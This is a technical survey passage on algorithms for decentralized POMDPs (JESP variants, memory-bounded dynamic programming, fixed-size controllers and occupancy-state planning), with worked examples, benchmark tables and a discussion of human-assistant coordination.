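Suppose the search starts with agent 2 always opening the left door. Agent 1's best response is to always open left too, which wins half the time. If it followed its signal instead, the team would win only when the prize is on the left and the signal is correct, with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Agent 2 can't improve by switching either, so the search stops at a win probability of 0.5. To reach 0.64, both agents would have to switch to following their signals at the same time, but JESP changes only one policy at a time.

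The outcome depends on the starting point. If agent 2 starts by following its signal, or by opening the opposite door, agent 1's best response is to follow its own signal, and the search ends at the optimum of 0.64. The other two of agent 2's four possible starting rules lead to 0.5. Ten random restarts would therefore all miss the optimum with a probability of only 1 in 1,024, but good starting points can be much rarer in larger problems.

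### Controllers in place of trees

Inf-JESP (2021) extends the method to an infinite horizon by giving each agent a finite-state controller. Agent 2's memory is then always one of a fixed number of nodes, so the best-response POMDP stays finite.

Inf-JESP passes this POMDP to SARSOP, a single-agent solver that returns a set of α-vectors, and converts these into a controller. The first node represents the α-vector that is best at the initial belief. For each observation that could follow, the algorithm updates the belief, finds the best α-vector for the new belief, and draws an arrow to that vector's node, creating the node if necessary. If an observation has probability zero at a node, the arrow leads back to the same node, because the observation may become possible if the other agent's policy later changes.

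With an exact POMDP solver and at most $K$ nodes per controller, the proof of convergence still applies, since each agent has at most $|A|^K K^{K|O|}$ deterministic controllers. This bound is about 2.4 billion for the tiger problem with five nodes, but the reported runs took on average between 3 and 36 best responses. In practice, SARSOP runs for at most five seconds per best response and returns an approximate solution. Inf-JESP keeps a new controller only if it raises the team's value, so the value still never falls, but the final controllers are close to an equilibrium only if SARSOP's solutions are close to exact.

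To find better starting points, You et al. first solve the problem as if the agents pooled all their observations. Each agent takes its own part of that plan. Since it can't see the others' observations, its controller either assumes the most likely ones or moves at random according to their probabilities. On the tiger problem, both versions led to a value of 13.44, almost the optimum, while single random starts averaged −35.47. One hundred random restarts also reached 13.44 but took 12,418 seconds instead of about 200. But on the Recycling problem, the pooled plans led to values of 25.65 and 26.57, worse than the random starts' average of 30.60.

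The low average on the tiger problem is plausible given its rewards. If agent 2 opens the left door at every step, the tiger moves each time, so listening gives agent 1 no useful information. Agent 1 then benefits from opening the left door too, because the reward is larger and the penalty lighter when both agents open the same door. The two agents can get stuck opening the left door forever, like the pair in the two-door game.

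### When only a simulator is available

Inf-JESP needs every transition and observation probability. For many large problems, only a simulator is available, a program that takes a state and a joint action and returns a next state, observations and a reward. *Monte-Carlo Search for an Equilibrium in Dec-POMDPs* (You, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) introduces MC-JESP, which adapts Inf-JESP to work with a simulator.

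To simulate a step for agent 1, MC-JESP reads agent 2's action from its current node, runs the simulator with both actions, and moves agent 2 to its next node. This gives a simulator of the best-response POMDP. The algorithm then builds agent 1's controller node by node, starting with the nodes the agent is most likely to reach. A belief is now a collection of simulated states, and POMCP, a form of Monte Carlo tree search for POMDPs, runs for one second to choose an action for each new node. If an observation leads to a belief very close to that of an existing node, or if the controller is full, the algorithm links to the node with the closest belief instead of creating another.

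The end point would be an exact equilibrium only with unlimited planning time, unlimited controller size and exact evaluation. The table compares both methods with FB-HSVI, a near-optimal solver that plans over occupancy states. All problems have an infinite horizon and a discount factor of 0.9. Inf-JESP and MC-JESP ran on different laptops, so small differences in running time mean little.

| Problem | States | FB-HSVI | Inf-JESP, best version | MC-JESP, best of 20 runs | MC-JESP, average run |
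|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 2 | 13.45 (154 s) | 13.44 (201 s) | 13.44 (5,620 s) | −2.33 (281 s) |
| Recycling | 4 | 31.93 (3 s) | 31.62 (3 s) | 31.92 (5,260 s) | 30.74 (263 s) |
| Grid3x3 | 81 | 5.80 (67 s) | 5.81 (2 s) | 5.81 (11,900 s) | 5.80 (595 s) |
| BoxPushing | 100 | 224.43 (1,715 s) | 220.25 (963 s) | 223.84 (9,740 s) | 220.94 (487 s) |
| Mars | 256 | 26.94 (74 s) | 26.91 (122 s) | 26.45 (6,980 s) | 25.89 (349 s) |

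Poor equilibria are a real difficulty on the tiger problem and a minor one on the other four. The tiger problem is the smallest of the five, but it is the hardest for this method because its agents have to coordinate so closely. More planning time per node raised MC-JESP's average on the tiger problem, but it also made the results less varied and a lucky good run less likely. Controller size matters more on the larger problems, and limiting controllers to 10 nodes instead of 50 lowered the values on BoxPushing and Mars.

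### Deterministic problems with millions of states

Best-response search can scale to much larger problems when only the initial state is random. *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (You, Schutz and colleagues, 2026) studies problems in which the initial state is uncertain, but the state and joint action determine every later transition and observation. In the paper's version of the Canadian traveller problem, agents cross a grid of roads to reach their goals, and some roads may be blocked. An agent sees a blockage only from an adjacent junction, but it also sees where the other agents are and can draw conclusions from their movements.

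In such a problem, the best-response POMDP is also deterministic. Agent 2's node determines its action, the current state and both actions determine the next state, the next state and the actions determine both observations, and agent 2's current node and observation determine its next node. The number of possibilities in agent 1's belief therefore never grows, and each observation can only rule some out. A specialised solver, Det-MCVI, takes advantage of this.

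The resulting algorithm, Iterative Deterministic POMDP Planning (IDPP), follows the JESP loop. Each agent computes its starting policy as if the others could see the full state and followed a fixed policy designed for full observability. This avoids planning over joint observations, which become too numerous to handle when each agent has more than a thousand possible observations.

The table gives average returns and solving times. "Failed" means the solver ran out of memory or exceeded 10,000 seconds. In the collecting problem, agents deliver boxes whose initial positions they do not know.

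| Problem | States | Inf-JESP | MC-JESP | IDPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller | 2,600 | 918 (24 s) | 874 (159 s) | 913 (2 s) |
| Traveller | 65,500 | failed | 744 (198 s) | 868 (15 s) |
| Traveller | 1.05 million | failed | 460 (1,381 s) | 798 (571 s) |
| Traveller | over 10 million | failed | 531 (4,116 s) | 873 (1,707 s) |
| Collecting | 4,700 | 186 (45 s) | 178 (384 s) | 184 (2 s) |
| Collecting | 52,900 | failed | 253 (629 s) | 268 (45 s) |
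| Collecting | 2.82 million | failed | 237 (8,510 s) | 316 (4,662 s) |

MAA* ran out of memory on the smallest traveller problem at horizon 10. On the largest one, MAPPO, a popular multi-agent reinforcement learning method, earned 253 after 10,000 training episodes.

No optimum is available for the large instances, so the table shows that IDPP beats its competitors there but not how far it falls short of the optimum. You et al. state that IDPP converges to an equilibrium but do not prove it. JESP's convergence proof applies if every best response is exact. But the published IDPP procedure adopts each new policy without checking that the value has risen, so an approximate best response could lower it.

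### Escaping poor equilibria with limited memory

Sinha and colleagues change how an agent chooses its response, whereas restarts and clever starting points change only where the search begins. Their algorithm, risk-seeking conservative policy iteration (RS-CPI), gives each agent a small fixed number of memory states. At every time step, the agent's latest observation and memory state determine its action and its next memory state. RS-CPI works backward from the last step and improves one agent's decision rule for one step at a time.

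The first change is to make the agents optimistic. Instead of the average of an uncertain return $X$, RS-CPI maximizes

$$\frac{1}{\lambda} \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda X}\right]$$

which gives extra weight to high returns when $\lambda$ is positive and approaches the ordinary average as $\lambda$ approaches zero. The search starts with a positive $\lambda$, lowers it gradually to zero, and continues there until it converges, so the final stage works on the original objective.

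This can move the agents to the better outcome in the one-move game from the first section, where both playing a is worth 2, both playing b is worth 6, and a mismatch is worth −10. Suppose agent 2 plays a with probability 0.9. On average, a is worth 0.8 to agent 1 and b is worth −8.4, so an ordinary best response leads both agents to a. With $\lambda = 1$, the scores become 1.9 for a and 3.7 for b. Agent 1 switches to b, agent 2 follows, and the team gets 6.

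Optimism does not help in the two-door game. The only possible rewards are 0 and 1, so the rule with the highest probability of winning has the highest score at every positive $\lambda$. Two agents that always open the left door would therefore keep doing so.

The second change is to move only part of the way to the new decision rule, using the mixture $(1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,\pi_{\text{new}}$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Full best responses make the policies deterministic after one round. Some situations then never occur, so changing what an agent would do in them can't improve the team's value. Mixing keeps some probability on the old policy's actions, so more situations still occur.

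For a fixed $\lambda$, Sinha and colleagues prove that no update lowers the objective and that the search converges to a point where no agent can gain by changing its decision rule at a single step. This is weaker than an equilibrium, because an agent with limited memory might gain by storing a fact at one step and using it at a later one, even though neither change would help alone. But each pass takes time polynomial in the numbers of states, actions, observations and memory states, and the algorithm's memory use grows only linearly with the horizon.

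The next table shows the values at horizon 100 for different numbers of memory states. With one memory state, an agent responds only to its latest observation and the time step. The last column gives the better of the values the paper quotes for FB-HSVI and PF-MAA*.

| Problem | 1 state | 2 states | 3 states | 4 states | Earlier solvers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | −123.0 | 120.3 | 145.1 | 152.0 | 170.9 |
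| BoxPushing | 2,228.6 | 2,352.2 | 2,410.7 | 2,421.3 | 2,433.5 |
| Mars | 252.6 | 252.0 | 253.9 | not tested | 249.9 |

On the Mars benchmark, agents with no memory of earlier observations beat the earlier solvers. Sinha and colleagues point out that large benchmarks can therefore be easier than they look. Good results on Mars are thus weak evidence that a solver can handle problems where agents must remember a lot. On the tiger problem, where memory matters, RS-CPI still falls well short.

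Both changes contribute to the results. With two memory states, removing either change or both cut the value on BoxPushing at horizon 100 from 2,352 to less than 800. On the tiger problem at the same horizon, the versions without mixing got −200, which is what the team gets if both agents listen at every step. The comparison used settings tuned for the full algorithm, which may exaggerate the differences.

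### Alternating between a human and an assistant

In an assistance game, the human's half of a round can be easier than the assistant's. When the human's policy is fixed, the assistant has to solve the assistance POMDP. When the assistant's policy is a fixed deterministic controller, the human sees all of the controller's inputs and can work out its current node $n$, so she can find her best response by solving an ordinary MDP with state $(s, \theta, n)$. In some assistance games, a single round of best responses is provably enough.

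IDPP also applies to the game if the environment is deterministic, because the draw of $\theta$ is then the only uncertain event and each player sees the other's actions exactly. However, the tests of IDPP did not include an assistance game, and the largest traveller problem had 16,384 possible initial states, far fewer than the number of goals in the Minecraft game.

A more basic difficulty is that the search computes the human's policy as well as the assistant's, while a real person has not agreed to follow it. In the cooking task, the players can make either meal in two steps, the minimum, under both of these plans:

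| | Human's first ingredient for a sandwich | Human's first ingredient for soup | Assistant's first ingredient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Bread | Meat | Bread |
| Plan B | Meat | Tomato | Bread |

Both plans are optimal, and alternating best responses could end at either. But starting with meat signals soup in plan A and a sandwich in plan B. Suppose the assistant follows plan A and the person follows plan B. If she wants a sandwich, she starts with meat, and the assistant concludes that she wants soup and adds a tomato. Finding the best joint policy would not prevent this mistake, because each player is following an optimal plan.

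An action outside the plan can be just as harmful. A person who wants soup may start with a tomato, which the human in plan A never does. An Inf-JESP controller treats this as an impossible observation and stays at the same node, so the assistant prepares a second unit of bread that the soup does not need.

Even if the search starts from a realistic human policy, later rounds replace that policy with a best response to the assistant's current controller. The computed human may therefore become less and less like the real one while the team's computed value rises. For human-robot interaction, You et al. suggest a more limited use of their method, in which the human's behaviour is defined independently and the solver computes only the assistant's best response. AssistanceZero does this approximately by training against a fixed human model.

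## Keeping a fixed number of policies per step (memory-bounded dynamic programming)

Best-response search holds a single policy per agent at any time, so a poor start can trap it. Dynamic programming holds a whole set of policy trees for each agent and postpones the choice between them until the end. Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues (2004), in *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, gave the first exact algorithm of this kind for several agents. It extends value iteration for POMDPs and works backwards from the last step, where each agent's trees are simply its actions. Two operations then alternate:

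1. **Backup.** For each agent, build every tree that is one step longer, by choosing an action for the root and, for each observation, one of the retained trees to continue with. With $|Q|$ retained trees, this makes $|A||Q|^{|O|}$ new ones.
2. **Pruning.** Delete every tree that the agent can do without, whatever the hidden state is and whichever of the retained trees its partner follows.

When the trees reach full length, the algorithm picks the pair with the highest value at the initial distribution.

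The value of a tree depends on both the state and the partner's tree, so its α-vector has an entry for each combination of state and partner's tree. A tree can be pruned if some other tree, or a lottery over other trees, has at least as high a value in every combination. Pruning one of agent 2's trees removes entries from agent 1's α-vectors, which may make more of agent 1's trees redundant. Pruning therefore alternates between the agents until neither can delete any more trees. This always preserves at least one optimal joint policy.

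In the two-door game, this test leaves nine of the 16 joint policies, although only one is optimal. It deletes the rule of opening the door opposite to the signal for both agents, because that rule is never better than following the signal. The rule of always opening the left door survives for both agents, because it is the best response when the other agent also always opens the left door.

In larger problems, the trees that survive pruning soon fill memory. Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues tested the algorithm on the channel problem, which has two actions and two observations per agent. After the fourth step, pruning had left roughly 330 of the 32,768 trees that brute force would have produced (about 1%). But the next backup turns 330 trees into about 218,000 per agent, and each tree needs a value for every combination of a hidden state and one of the partner's 218,000 trees. On a machine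 with two gigabytes of memory, the algorithm did not get past the fourth step.

### Retaining trees for likely beliefs only

Most of the surviving trees are useless, because they are best only at beliefs that never arise or against partner trees that will not be part of the solution. A solver that works backwards can't tell which ones these are, since it has not yet decided what the agents do in the earlier steps. Seuken and Zilberstein, in *Memory-Bounded Dynamic Programming for DEC-POMDPs* (2007), got around this by guessing the earlier steps. Their algorithm, MBDP, retains at most $k$ trees per agent at each step:

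1. Pick a simple heuristic policy for the earlier steps, such as random actions or the actions the agents would take if they could see the state. Run it from the start to get a likely belief about the hidden state at the present step.
2. Evaluate every pair of candidate trees at this belief. Retain the best pair and remove its two trees from the candidates.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 until each agent has $k$ retained trees.
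4. Back up the retained trees to get the candidates for the step before, and start again.

The solver uses the beliefs only to evaluate candidate trees, and the agents don't need to know them when they act. During execution, agent 1 may continue with a tree retained for one belief while agent 2 continues with a tree retained for another. The backup accounts for this by evaluating each pair of candidates over all combinations of observations the two agents might receive. Once the solver has a complete joint policy, it can use that policy as the heuristic for a second run.

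Each agent has $|A|k^{|O|}$ candidates after a backup, and the solver has to compare all pairs of them:

| Problem | Actions | Observations | Trees retained | Candidates per agent | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 3 | 2 | 3 | 27 | 729 |
| BoxPushing | 4 | 5 | 3 | 972 | 944,784 |
| A small problem with 5 observations | 2 | 5 | 5 | 6,250 | 39,062,500 |

These numbers are the same at every step, so doubling the horizon doubles the number of backups without changing their size. The solver computes each new tree's value from the stored values of its subtrees, so it never has to go through the whole tree. Memory also grows in proportion to the horizon, because each new tree adds only one node, with an arrow for each observation to a tree already in memory. With three trees per step, a policy for 100,000 steps needs about 300,000 nodes per agent, whereas the same policy written out as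 a full tree would have more than $2^{99,999}$ nodes.

MBDP reached horizon 100,000 on the tiger problem and, in under 24 hours, on the channel problem, according to *Improved Memory-Bounded Dynamic Programming for Decentralized POMDPs* (Seuken and Zilberstein, 2012; first presented in 2007). Earlier approximate solvers had stopped at about horizon 10.

A problem with a long horizon can still be easy, though. On the channel problem at horizon 100, MBDP's policy was worth 90.29, but a very simple policy does almost as well. One sender starts with a message and has a new one 90% of the time, so if it always sends and the other never does, the team earns 1 + 99 × 0.9 = 90.1 on average.

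### Problems with more observations

The number of candidates still grows exponentially with the number of observations. The improved version of MBDP limits this growth by backing up only the most likely observations. For example, a robot that has just turned away from a door is unlikely to see that door at the next step. The solver takes a likely belief $b$ and the joint action $a$ that the heuristic prescribes for it, computes the probability of each joint observation, and selects the few most likely observations for each agent. It builds trees with branches for only these observations, then fills each missing branch by trying each retained tree there and keeping the one that gives the highest value.

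Seuken and Zilberstein introduced the BoxPushing benchmark in this paper because the original MBDP could not handle it. With three retained trees, considering three of the five observations cuts the candidates per agent from 972 to 108, and considering two cuts them to 36. The improved version took about 30 seconds per step with two observations and 500 seconds with three, so a horizon of 100 takes about 14 hours with three observations.

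With three observations, the algorithm found policies worth 189.3 at horizon 10 and 2,112 at horizon 100, while random behaviour earned −8.3 and −120.6. Seuken and Zilberstein call these results preliminary and advise against using them for comparisons. A later search by Koops and colleagues found better policies, worth 224.3 at horizon 10 and 2,433.5 at horizon 100.

Partial backups work well when a few observations account for nearly all the probability. Assistance games can easily violate this condition, because the human's observation includes the goal and she therefore has at least as many possible observations as goals. With 20 goals and three retained trees, a full backup would produce 3.5 billion candidates for each of her actions. If the goals are equally likely, a partial backup over three observations covers at most three goals, and for the others she must use whichever retained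 trees fit best.

### Choosing the retained trees better

Later point-based methods kept the limit of $k$ trees but changed how the solver finds and selects them. Point-based incremental pruning (PBIP, 2009) avoids listing all the candidates. For each belief, it builds the best joint tree by fixing the joint action first and then the continuation after each joint observation. It rules out unfinished trees using an optimistic estimate that assumes the agents share their observations in the parts not yet filled in. The search is still exponential in the number of observations in the worst case, but it usually skips most of the candidates.

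Corona and Charpillet (2012), in *Distribution over Beliefs for Memory Bounded Dec-POMDP Planning*, changed the selection itself. MBDP and PBIP choose each pair of trees for a single belief, so seven retained trees reflect only seven beliefs. Corona and Charpillet's algorithm, PSMBDP, samples a larger set of beliefs $B$, typically 100, and looks for the sets of trees $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ that do best on all of them together:

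$$\max_{Q_1, Q_2} \sum_{b \in B} \; \max_{q_1 \in Q_1,\, q_2 \in Q_2} V_{q_1, q_2}(b) \quad \text{with } |Q_1|, |Q_2| \leq k$$

Solving this exactly would take too long, so PSMBDP starts with the pair that is best on average. It then adds one tree at a time, for one agent and then the other, choosing the tree that raises the sum most. It stops early if no tree raises the sum.

The table shows average results on the tiger problem at horizon 100.

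| Method | Limit on trees | Value | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBDP | 7 | 91.6 | 5.9 s |
| PBIP | 7 | 88.3 | 0.3 s |
| PSMBDP, new belief heuristic | 7 | 91.2 | 0.6 s |
| PSMBDP, MBDP's belief heuristic | 7 | 166.3 | 1.7 s |
| MBDP | 20 | 138.4 | 540.6 s |
| PBIP | 20 | 139.7 | 14.8 s |

The two PSMBDP rows differ only in where the beliefs come from. The new heuristic samples the beliefs of an imaginary agent that sees everyone's observations, while MBDP's heuristic uses the distribution of states under the heuristic policy. Switching to the new heuristic raises the result from 91 to 166, close to the 170.9 achieved by the best policy Koops and colleagues found. PSMBDP usually retained only about five trees per step, so five well-chosen trees can give a better result than the 20 that MBDP retained in a run 300 times as long.

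On other problems, the new heuristic worked well. In a firefighting problem with two agents, four houses and a horizon of 50, PSMBDP's policy was worth −97.4 and PBIP's −183.1, with similar running times. On BoxPushing at horizon 20, with nine trees, PSMBDP did only slightly better, reaching 444 against 432 for a faster version of PBIP. Agents that could see the state would earn 511. These methods provide no way to tell beforehand which heuristic will suit a new problem.

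### How far from the optimum

Seuken and Zilberstein prove a bound on the value lost through partial backups. Let $\varepsilon$ be the lowest total probability of the observations considered, at any step and after any history and joint action. Over a horizon of $T$ steps, the loss is at most

$$T^2 (1 - \varepsilon)(R_{\max} - R_{\min})$$

where $R_{\max}$ and $R_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest rewards possible in one step. The bound falls to zero when the backup covers every observation. But two policies can never differ by more than $T(R_{\max} - R_{\min})$ anyway, so the bound is informative only if $1 - \varepsilon$ is smaller than $1/T$. At horizon 100, the observations considered would need a total probability above 99% in every situation. Seuken and Zilberstein themselves regard the bound as mainly of theoretical interest.

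It also leaves out the larger source of error, which is that the solver discards trees that were not best at the sampled beliefs. For a single agent, a solver can make this error arbitrarily small by sampling beliefs about the state densely enough. In a Dec-POMDP, it would also have to sample beliefs about the partner, but the solver builds trees from the last step backward, so the partner's policy for the earlier steps does not exist yet.

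*Bounded Dynamic Programming for Decentralized POMDPs* (Amato, Carlin and Zilberstein, 2007) presents an algorithm that fixes the permitted error instead of the number of policies. It takes that error as an input and returns a policy within it, if it can solve the problem at all. Because finding a policy within a given error is itself computationally hard, no such algorithm can be fast on every problem.

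### Controllers of fixed size

An infinite-horizon problem has no last step to start from, so the solver limits the number of nodes in each agent's finite-state controller instead. The exact policy iteration of Bernstein and colleagues (2014) has no such limit. It adds nodes with exhaustive backups, then uses linear programs to remove nodes or improve them without lowering the value. Given enough time, it comes within any chosen margin of the optimum, but the controllers usually outgrow the available memory first.

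Amato, Bernstein and Zilberstein (2012), in *Optimizing Memory-Bounded Controllers for Decentralized POMDPs*, fix the number of nodes and treat everything else as unknowns in one optimization problem. For two agents, the unknowns are:

- $x_i(a_i \mid q_i)$, the probability that agent $i$ takes action $a_i$ at node $q_i$;
- $y_i(q_i' \mid q_i, a_i, o_i)$, the probability that it then moves to node $q_i'$ after observation $o_i$;
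- $z(q_1, q_2, s)$, the team's value when the agents are at nodes $q_1$ and $q_2$ and the state is $s$.

The objective is the value at the starting nodes, averaged over the initial distribution of states. The constraints require the probabilities to be valid, each agent to use only its own information, and the values to be consistent with the controllers:

$$z(q_1,q_2,s) = \sum_{a_1,a_2} x_1 x_2 \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) \sum_{o_1,o_2} P(o \mid a,s') \sum_{q_1',q_2'} y_1 y_2\, z(q_1',q_2',s') \Big]$$

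This is a nonlinear program because the unknowns multiply one another. Its global optimum is the best pair of controllers of the given size, but available solvers guarantee only a local optimum, which small changes cannot improve. In the one-move game from the first section, a solver that starts with both agents playing *a* will stay there, even though it can adjust both agents at once, because a small shift towards *b* loses more from mismatches than it gains.

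Amato and colleagues compared their method with DEC-BPI (2005), which improves one node of one agent's controller at a time. DEC-BPI accepts a change only if it does not lower the value in any state or at any node of the other agents, so it rejects changes that would help in the situations the team actually meets. The table shows values and times on the channel problem, averaged over ten random starts with a discount factor of 0.9.

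| Nodes per agent | DEC-BPI | Nonlinear program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.69 (under 1 s) | 9.1 (1 s) |
| 2 | 4.07 (under 1 s) | 9.1 (3 s) |
| 3 | 8.64 (2 s) | 9.1 (764 s) |
| 4 | 7.86 (5 s) | 9.1 (4,061 s) |

The value of 9.1 is again what the team earns if the busy sender always sends and the other never does, which requires no memory. The nonlinear program finds this policy every time and DEC-BPI often misses it, but extra nodes only increase the running time. On the tiger problem, DEC-BPI's average stayed below −50 even with 22 nodes per agent, while two agents that always listen would get −20. The nonlinear program beat DEC-BPI's average with a single node.

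A shared source of randomness can partly make up for limited memory. At each step, both agents see the same random signal, such as a coin toss, which contains no information about the state. With unlimited memory, the signal would add nothing over a finite horizon, since some deterministic joint policy is already optimal. Agents with small controllers can use it to coordinate, for example by opening the same door when the coin shows heads. In the experiments, a two-valued signal greatly improved results on the tiger problem but helped on Recycling only when the controllers were small.

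*Point Based Value Iteration with Optimal Belief Compression for Dec-POMDPs* (2013) describes a method that limits the number of beliefs an agent can distinguish instead of the number of controller nodes. This limit turns the Dec-POMDP into a POMDP in which a single action prescribes what every agent does at each of its beliefs, so the number of actions grows exponentially with the number of beliefs. The paper reports better results than all previous algorithms on all but one of the standard infinite-horizon benchmarks.

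## Planning over occupancy states

A solver that works forward from the first step has already chosen the earlier decision rules, so it doesn't have to guess what the agents did in those steps, as memory-bounded solvers do. It can compute the probability of each combination of hidden state and agents' local histories. This distribution is called the occupancy state, and it plays the same role in a Dec-POMDP as the belief does in a POMDP.

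*Optimally Solving Dec-POMDPs as Continuous-State MDPs* (Dibangoye, Amato and colleagues, 2013) uses occupancy states to turn a Dec-POMDP into a problem for a single decision-maker. The same group developed the method in a 2016 journal article of the same title. Their solver, FB-HSVI, produced several of the comparison values in the earlier sections.

### A planner that sees none of the observations

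A central planner can write the instructions for both agents before they start. For each step, it picks a joint decision rule, which assigns an action to each local history that either agent might have by then. The agents then carry out their instructions without further contact with the planner.

The planner never finds out what the agents observe. It can still calculate how likely each combination of hidden state and histories is, given the decision rules it has chosen so far. Let $h = (h_1, h_2)$ be a pair of local histories and $\xi(s, h)$ the probability that the hidden state is $s$ and the agents have these histories. The function $\xi$ is the occupancy state. If the planner now chooses the joint decision rule $\delta$, the agents take the joint action $a = \delta(h)$, and the next occupancy state is

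$$\xi'(s', (h, a, o)) = \sum_s \xi(s, h)\, P(s' \mid s, a)\, P(o \mid a, s')$$

where $o$ is the pair of new observations. Histories that contain any other action have probability zero. The expected reward for the step is

$$R(\xi, \delta) = \sum_{s, h} \xi(s, h)\, R(s, \delta(h))$$

In the tiger problem, suppose the planner tells both agents to listen at the first step. The joint probability that the tiger is on the left and both agents hear it there is 0.5 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.361. For a tiger on the left, the joint probability is about 0.064 for each of the two cases where the agents hear it on different sides, and about 0.011 for the case where both hear it on the right. The four entries for a tiger on the right mirror these.

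This one distribution contains every belief that either agent could have. Agent 1 hears the tiger on the left with probability 0.5, and the probability that it hears this and the tiger really is on the left is 0.425, so its belief is 0.425/0.5 = 0.85. The same entries give a probability of 0.745 that its partner has heard the same thing. An agent's belief depends on what it hears, but the planner's problem is deterministic because the occupancy state depends only on the plan. Listening at the first step, for example, always leads to the same occupancy state.

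### Why nothing else about the past matters

Both formulas use the past only through $\xi$. If two different sequences of decision rules lead to the same occupancy state, any continuation therefore earns the same after either of them, and the planner can forget how it got there. This makes the occupancy state a sufficient statistic for planning, and dynamic programming works on it as it does on the states of an MDP:

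$$V_t(\xi) = \max_{\delta} \left[ R(\xi, \delta) + \gamma V_{t+1}(\xi') \right]$$

The proof is by backward induction. After the last step, the remaining value is zero whatever happened before. If the best remaining value from step $t+1$ depends only on the occupancy state at that step, then both terms in the brackets depend only on $\xi$ and $\delta$, so the best remaining value from step $t$ also depends only on the occupancy state at that step.

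The reduction is exact, but the difficulty becomes the size of the occupancy state. After both agents in the tiger problem have listened three times, the occupancy state has 128 entries (two tiger positions and eight histories per agent). After they have listened 19 times, it has about 550 billion. Merging histories with the same number of growls from the left reduces these numbers to 32 and 800. In *Conservative Policy Iteration for Zero-Sum POSGs*, which covers two competing players, Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye (2026) identify the main obstacle as this growth with the horizon, rather than the recursion.

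In some problems, the occupancy state does not have to grow over time. For the grid-meeting problem, a joint distribution over the two agents' positions is enough. On an 8 × 8 grid, this distribution has 4,096 entries at every step, however long the horizon is. Dibangoye and colleagues used this simpler form in 2012, before the general one.

The update also requires all transition and observation probabilities. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) therefore classifies the reduction as a planning tool that can be used for learning only with further assumptions about the model.

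### The two-door game solved

In the two-door game, the agents have received their signals but have not yet acted, so the occupancy state has eight entries:

| Signals (agent 1, agent 2) | Prize on the left | Prize on the right |
|---|---|---|
| left, left | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| left, right | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| right, left | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| right, right | 0.02 | 0.32 |

The first entry is the probability of a prize on the left (0.5) times the probability that both signals are correct (0.8 × 0.8). A joint decision rule wins in the cases where it sends both agents to the prize, so its value is the sum of those entries. The 16 joint rules fall into seven groups:

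| Joint rules | How many | Winning entries | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both follow their signals | 1 | 0.32 + 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Both always open the same door | 2 | 0.32 + 0.08 + 0.08 + 0.02 | 0.50 |
| One follows its signal, the other always opens one door | 4 | 0.32 + 0.08 | 0.40 |
| One follows its signal, the other opens the opposite door | 2 | 0.08 + 0.08 | 0.16 |
| One opens the door opposite to its signal, the other always opens one door | 4 | 0.08 + 0.02 | 0.10 |
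| Both open the door opposite to their signals | 1 | 0.02 + 0.02 | 0.04 |
| One always opens left, the other always opens right | 2 | none | 0 |

The optimum is 0.64, and the planner can't get stuck at 0.50 as best-response search can, because it compares the joint rules directly.

### Why the optimal value is piecewise linear and convex

Now let the prize be on the left with probability $p$ instead of 0.5. If both agents follow their signals, they win with probability 0.64 for every $p$, because both signals are correct with that probability wherever the prize is. If both always open the left door, they win with probability $p$, and if both always open the right door, with probability $1 - p$. None of the other 13 joint rules is ever better than the best of these three, so the optimal value is

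$$V(p) = \max(0.64,\; p,\; 1 - p)$$

Its graph is flat between 0.36 and 0.64 and rises in a straight line on either side. The agents should follow their signals only in the flat part. At $p = 0.7$, for example, both should open the left door whatever they hear. An agent playing alone would still do better to follow its signal, but two agents who follow their signals also risk opening different doors.

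In every finite-horizon Dec-POMDP, the optimal value function is piecewise linear and convex in the occupancy state. The value of a fixed plan for the remaining steps is an average weighted by the probabilities in the occupancy state, so it is a linear function of the occupancy state. The plan's α-vector has one entry for each combination of a hidden state and a pair of histories. There are finitely many deterministic plans, and the optimal value at each occupancy state is the maximum of their linear functions.

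Convexity lets a solver bound the optimal value at occupancy states it has never visited. Suppose it has solved the two-door game only at $p = 0.5$, where the best plan is to follow the signals, and at $p = 1$, where the best plan is to open the left door. At $p = 0.75$, these plans are worth 0.64 and 0.75, so the optimum is at least 0.75. A convex curve never rises above the straight line between two of its points, so the optimum is also at most 0.82, halfway between the optimal values of 0.64 at $p = 0.5$ and 1 at $p = 1$. These bounds are only 0.07 apart, and finding them requires no search at $p = 0.75$.

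### Stopping within ε of the optimum

Heuristic search value iteration (HSVI) is a POMDP method that repeatedly narrows such a pair of bounds. FB-HSVI applies it to occupancy states. The lower bound comes from α-vectors of plans that the agents could carry out. The upper bound starts from an optimistic estimate of the kind MAA* uses and interpolates between the points that the solver has visited. The search then repeats these steps:

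1. Start at the initial occupancy state.
2. Choose the joint decision rule that looks best according to the upper bound, and compute the next occupancy state. Continue until the horizon ends or the two bounds are close enough.
3. Go back along the path and improve both bounds at each occupancy state on it.
4. Stop when the bounds at the initial occupancy state differ by at most ε.

The optimal value lies between the two bounds, so the plan that gives the lower bound is then within ε of optimal. Following the upper bound in step 2 sends the search where that bound could be most wrong. If a decision rule was chosen only because its estimate was too high, visiting it lowers the estimate, and the next run follows a different rule.

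"FB" stands for "feature-based". Dibangoye and colleagues look for a short description of each history that keeps the information needed for planning, and they treat equivalent histories as one. This shrinks the occupancy states and lets a value computed at one occupancy state apply to more of the others.

For an infinite horizon with discounting, the solver can stop planning at the point where the remaining rewards are too small to matter. If no reward exceeds $c$ in size, a horizon of $\log_\gamma \left((1-\gamma)\varepsilon / c\right)$, rounded up, loses at most ε. With a discount factor of 0.9, rewards of up to 100 and an ε of 0.1, the horizon is 88 steps.

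### The cost of a single choice

All of this assumes that the solver can find the best joint decision rule at a given occupancy state. In the two-door game, it compares 16 joint rules. At the fourth step of the tiger problem, there are 43 million if no histories are merged. The solver has to make this choice each time it visits an occupancy state, which happens many times.

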